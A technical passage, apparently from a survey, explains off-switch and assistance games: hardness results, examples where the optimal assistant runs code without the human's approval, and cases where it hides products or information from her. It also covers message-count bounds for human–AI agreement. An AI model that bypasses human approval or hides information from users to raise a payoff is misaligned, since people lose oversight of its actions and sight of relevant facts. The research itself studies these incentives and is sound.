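Emmons and colleagues point out that these games are equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard. The problem is equally hard in the worst case when the assistant knows exactly what the human wants, because a game with only one possible goal is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. If the players shared all their private information, they would again face a POMDP. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier.

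A game with a single decision is easier than this, though still hard. Garber and colleagues study off-switch games in which the two players see different things. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some pair of policies reaches a given expected payoff. The problem is in NP because a pair consists of two short tables, and a computer can quickly calculate the pair's expected payoff.

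The hardness proof uses MAX-CUT, the standard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the game, the human and the assistant each see one randomly chosen point. Acting helps if a link joins their two points, but it is disastrous if they have the same point. The assistant therefore never acts without asking, and the points where it proposes acting cannot overlap with the points where the human approves. The expected payoff equals the number of links between these two groups.

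Coordinating the two tables is the hard part. If the human decides from her own observation and ignores what she could infer from the assistant's waiting, an algorithm can find her policy and the assistant's best response in polynomial time.

### Running code without asking

In the original game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a rational human knows the value of the proposed action, so the robot never loses by waiting for her decision. Garber and colleagues show how this changes when she knows only part of what matters.

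A human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, discard it, or wait for her to approve or refuse. Discarded or refused code earns 0, and running it earns:

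| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the only optimal pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits when the code is modern. When it waits, the human therefore knows that the code is modern, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Given her policy, the expected payoff with legacy code is 1 if the assistant runs it and −0.5 if it waits, because she would refuse the code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. The incentive to defer, Δ, is therefore −1.5, even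 though she is rational and asking her carries no penalty.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and they would earn 2, the maximum in this game. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell her all of it, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. If the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. Neither result requires anyone to know the full state of the world.

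The optimal pair maximises the shared payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, in which case avoiding the off switch to maximise it may be a bad idea. In this game, the best pair in which the assistant never runs code without approval has it discard all legacy code and wait with modern code. That pair earns 5/4 = 1.25, so keeping the human in control would lower the payoff by 0.5.

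### How a message can reduce deference

Private information causes the assistant to bypass the human, but giving the human more information can make the assistant defer to her less. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant with three versions of the operating system. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits, and the expected payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, she can tell version 1.0 from 1.1 and makes better decisions about one kind of code. The same decisions are wrong for the other kind, so the assistant runs that kind without asking. The expected payoff rises to 1.33, but the assistant waits only half the time.

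A limited message can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant has one of three kinds of code and the human is running one of four systems. All 12 combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1** | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| **System 2** | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| **System 3** | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| **System 4** | +20 | +20 | +20 |

With no messages, the assistant does best to wait every time. The human approves only on system 4, and they expect 60/12 = 5.

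Suppose the assistant can send one of two messages before she decides. It can tell her whether it has code 1 or code 2, and each then earns 10 + 20 = 30 over the four systems. If it also waited with code 3, it would have to reuse one of the messages, and she couldn't tell which of two codes it had. Code 3 does little harm on any system, so the assistant runs it without asking and earns 19. The average is 79/12, or about 6.58, compared with 6.5 for the best policy that always waits. With a third message, the assistant can identify every code, and always waiting is best again, at about 6.92.

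The assistant therefore defers every time with no messages, two-thirds of the time with two, and every time with three. The table adapts an example by Garber and colleagues. In their version, always waiting ties for the best policy when there are two messages, and a small increase in one payoff breaks the tie. They also show that if codes 1 and 2 are rare but have large payoffs, the assistant can go from always deferring to almost never deferring when it gains one more message.

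More messages never lower the best achievable payoff, because the players can ignore them. In these examples, waiting is a signal about what the assistant has seen, and a new message or observation can change which signal is most useful. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also assume a single round, free feedback and a rational human.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

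Giving the human more information can lower the payoff if she ignores what she could infer from the assistant's waiting. In another game by Garber and colleagues, such a human refuses an action when she sees more detail, even though the assistant would have proposed it only when it was safe. The expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so an assistant that could choose what she sees would show her less.

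Emmons and colleagues study this kind of choice in general. They say an action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give her more information. In some cases, the optimal assistant reveals information instead. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she does best to skip the experiment and earn 0. The optimal assistant turns logging on first, so she runs the experiment only when the software works, and their expected reward is 0.5.

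The assistant may have a reason to hide information from the human if it knows something that it cannot tell her. Suppose she asks for a list of available versions of a software package and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. If two of the five versions are compatible, a random choice from the full list works 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, any version she chooses will work, even if she does not know that the list was edited.

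Emmons and colleagues prove that some games have no optimal pair without such interference, even if the human is perfectly rational. But if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. They therefore also define interference for whole policies and prove that every game has an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to what she cannot see, though a real user may not know the policy.

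An assistant may also hide something to learn what the human wants. Suppose the human is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which type of processor she prefers, which the assistant will need to know when it later picks machines for her. This counts as interference even when we consider the assistant's whole policy.

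She could make this trick unnecessary by using her choice as a code, for example, taking the first machine if she prefers graphics processors. Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible because she would have to ignore her preference between the machines in front of her. The incentive also disappears if the players can send each other messages.

The third incentive arises when the human makes mistakes. In the paper's example, she has to pick one of two settings. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She could learn which is better and by how much from a long manual, or only which is better from a short summary. If she makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1, she earns about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, a difference of under 2%. The summary does better because people in the Boltzmann model choose more carefully when more is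 at stake, and with the summary she treats every choice as though 4 is at stake. The effort of reading the manual is not part of the model.

| Why the assistant hides something | The incentive disappears if | It can remain even if |
|---|---|---|
| To tell the human something | It has no private information, or can send her free messages | She is perfectly rational |
| To learn her preferences | She uses her choices as signals, or both can send free messages | The assistant has no private information |
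| To make her choice easier | She is perfectly rational | Neither player has private information |

Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time and effort, and that people may misunderstand them. They therefore expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text.

They also simulated a shopping game to measure how much hiding helps. Each of five products has two attributes, both drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide products from her. She then chooses by the attribute she can see, with Boltzmann errors. They varied how many attributes the assistant saw, how many products it hid and how error-prone the human was, running 30,000 trials for each setting.

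When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more products it paid to hide, up to a point. Suppose it sees its attribute for all five products and she always picks the best product she can see. The expected value can then be calculated directly:

| Products hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

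Hiding four products leaves the human no choice, so what she knows goes unused. But when the simulated human chose almost at random, hiding four was best even for an assistant that saw only two attributes. The experiment tested one simple game and did not involve real people.

### How much the players would have to tell each other

Several of these problems disappear if the players can share what they know, so it matters how much they would have to communicate. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, counts the messages that a group of people and AI systems must exchange to reach agreement. The final version appeared in 2026 as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*.

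The group has N members, each with their own prior and private information. Each of their M objectives assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The members exchange messages until, for every objective, their expected values differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, a person and an assistant might talk until their estimates of how well a plan would work are within 0.01 of each other.

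In the worst case, the members have to exchange a number of bits of the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε).

Stating a number between 0 and 1 to the nearest hundredth takes about seven bits. The total number of bits doubles when the number of objectives doubles, because unrelated objectives need separate statements. It quadruples when the number of members, N, doubles, because the number of pairs that have to agree grows roughly with the square of N.

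The bound is on communication, so more computing power does not lower it. A member with unlimited computing power can work out everything that follows from what it knows, but it cannot work out what only someone else has observed. Nayebi concludes that no amount of computing power or rationality avoids this overhead once M or N is large enough.

For one person with one assistant and one objective, the lower bound is tiny. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 27 bits, leaving out an unspecified constant. Nayebi's own method for two members may need far more messages, on the order of

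D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible task states. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to make D about a billion. The D term comes from reconciling different priors. Nayebi cites a result by Aaronson that two agents who start with the same prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Members with limited computing power and noisy messages may need exponentially more time.

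Nayebi treats the standard assistance game as a special case with two members and one objective. Its players share a prior, so they do not have to reconcile different ones. They also aim to maximise reward, so they need to agree only as far as agreement improves their actions. The kitchen robot, for example, stopped asking which meal the human wanted once it was about 92% sure, although she was certain. Two players can also agree on a plan's expected value and both be wrong. A lower bound on the messages needed for agreement is therefore not a lower bound on how much an assistant must learn to be useful.

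Nayebi also concludes that when there are many states, limited samples systematically miss rare states with large losses. In the 2026 version, Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases instead of covering all cases evenly.

### What to compare an approximate assistant with

An assistant that runs code without asking may have solved its game exactly. Here are three assistants for the file-deletion game, each paired with a human who gives the best reply to its policy:

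| Assistant | How often it waits | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Runs legacy code, waits with modern code (exact solution) | Half the time | 1.75 |
| Always waits | Always | 1.00 |
| Runs modern code, waits with legacy code | Half the time | 0.75 |

On a test that counted how often each assistant deferred, the one that always waits would score higher than the exact solution, and the exact solution would score the same as the worst of the three.

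An approximation can make an assistant defer too much. In the game with three kinds of code and two messages, a human who considers only her own observation would approve on system 4 and refuse otherwise. The assistant's best response to her is always to wait. A computer can find this pair of policies quickly, but the pair earns 5 instead of 6.58.

A fair test therefore compares an approximate assistant with the exact solution of the same game, with the same observations and messages. The file-deletion game has only 36 pairs of deterministic policies, so a computer can check them all. In larger games, the exact solution may be too hard to compute, but a tester can still look for situations in which the human knew everything relevant that the assistant knew. If she is rational and asking is free, bypassing her cannot raise the payoff in those situations, so an assistant that calculates that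 it would has made an error or has a wrong model.
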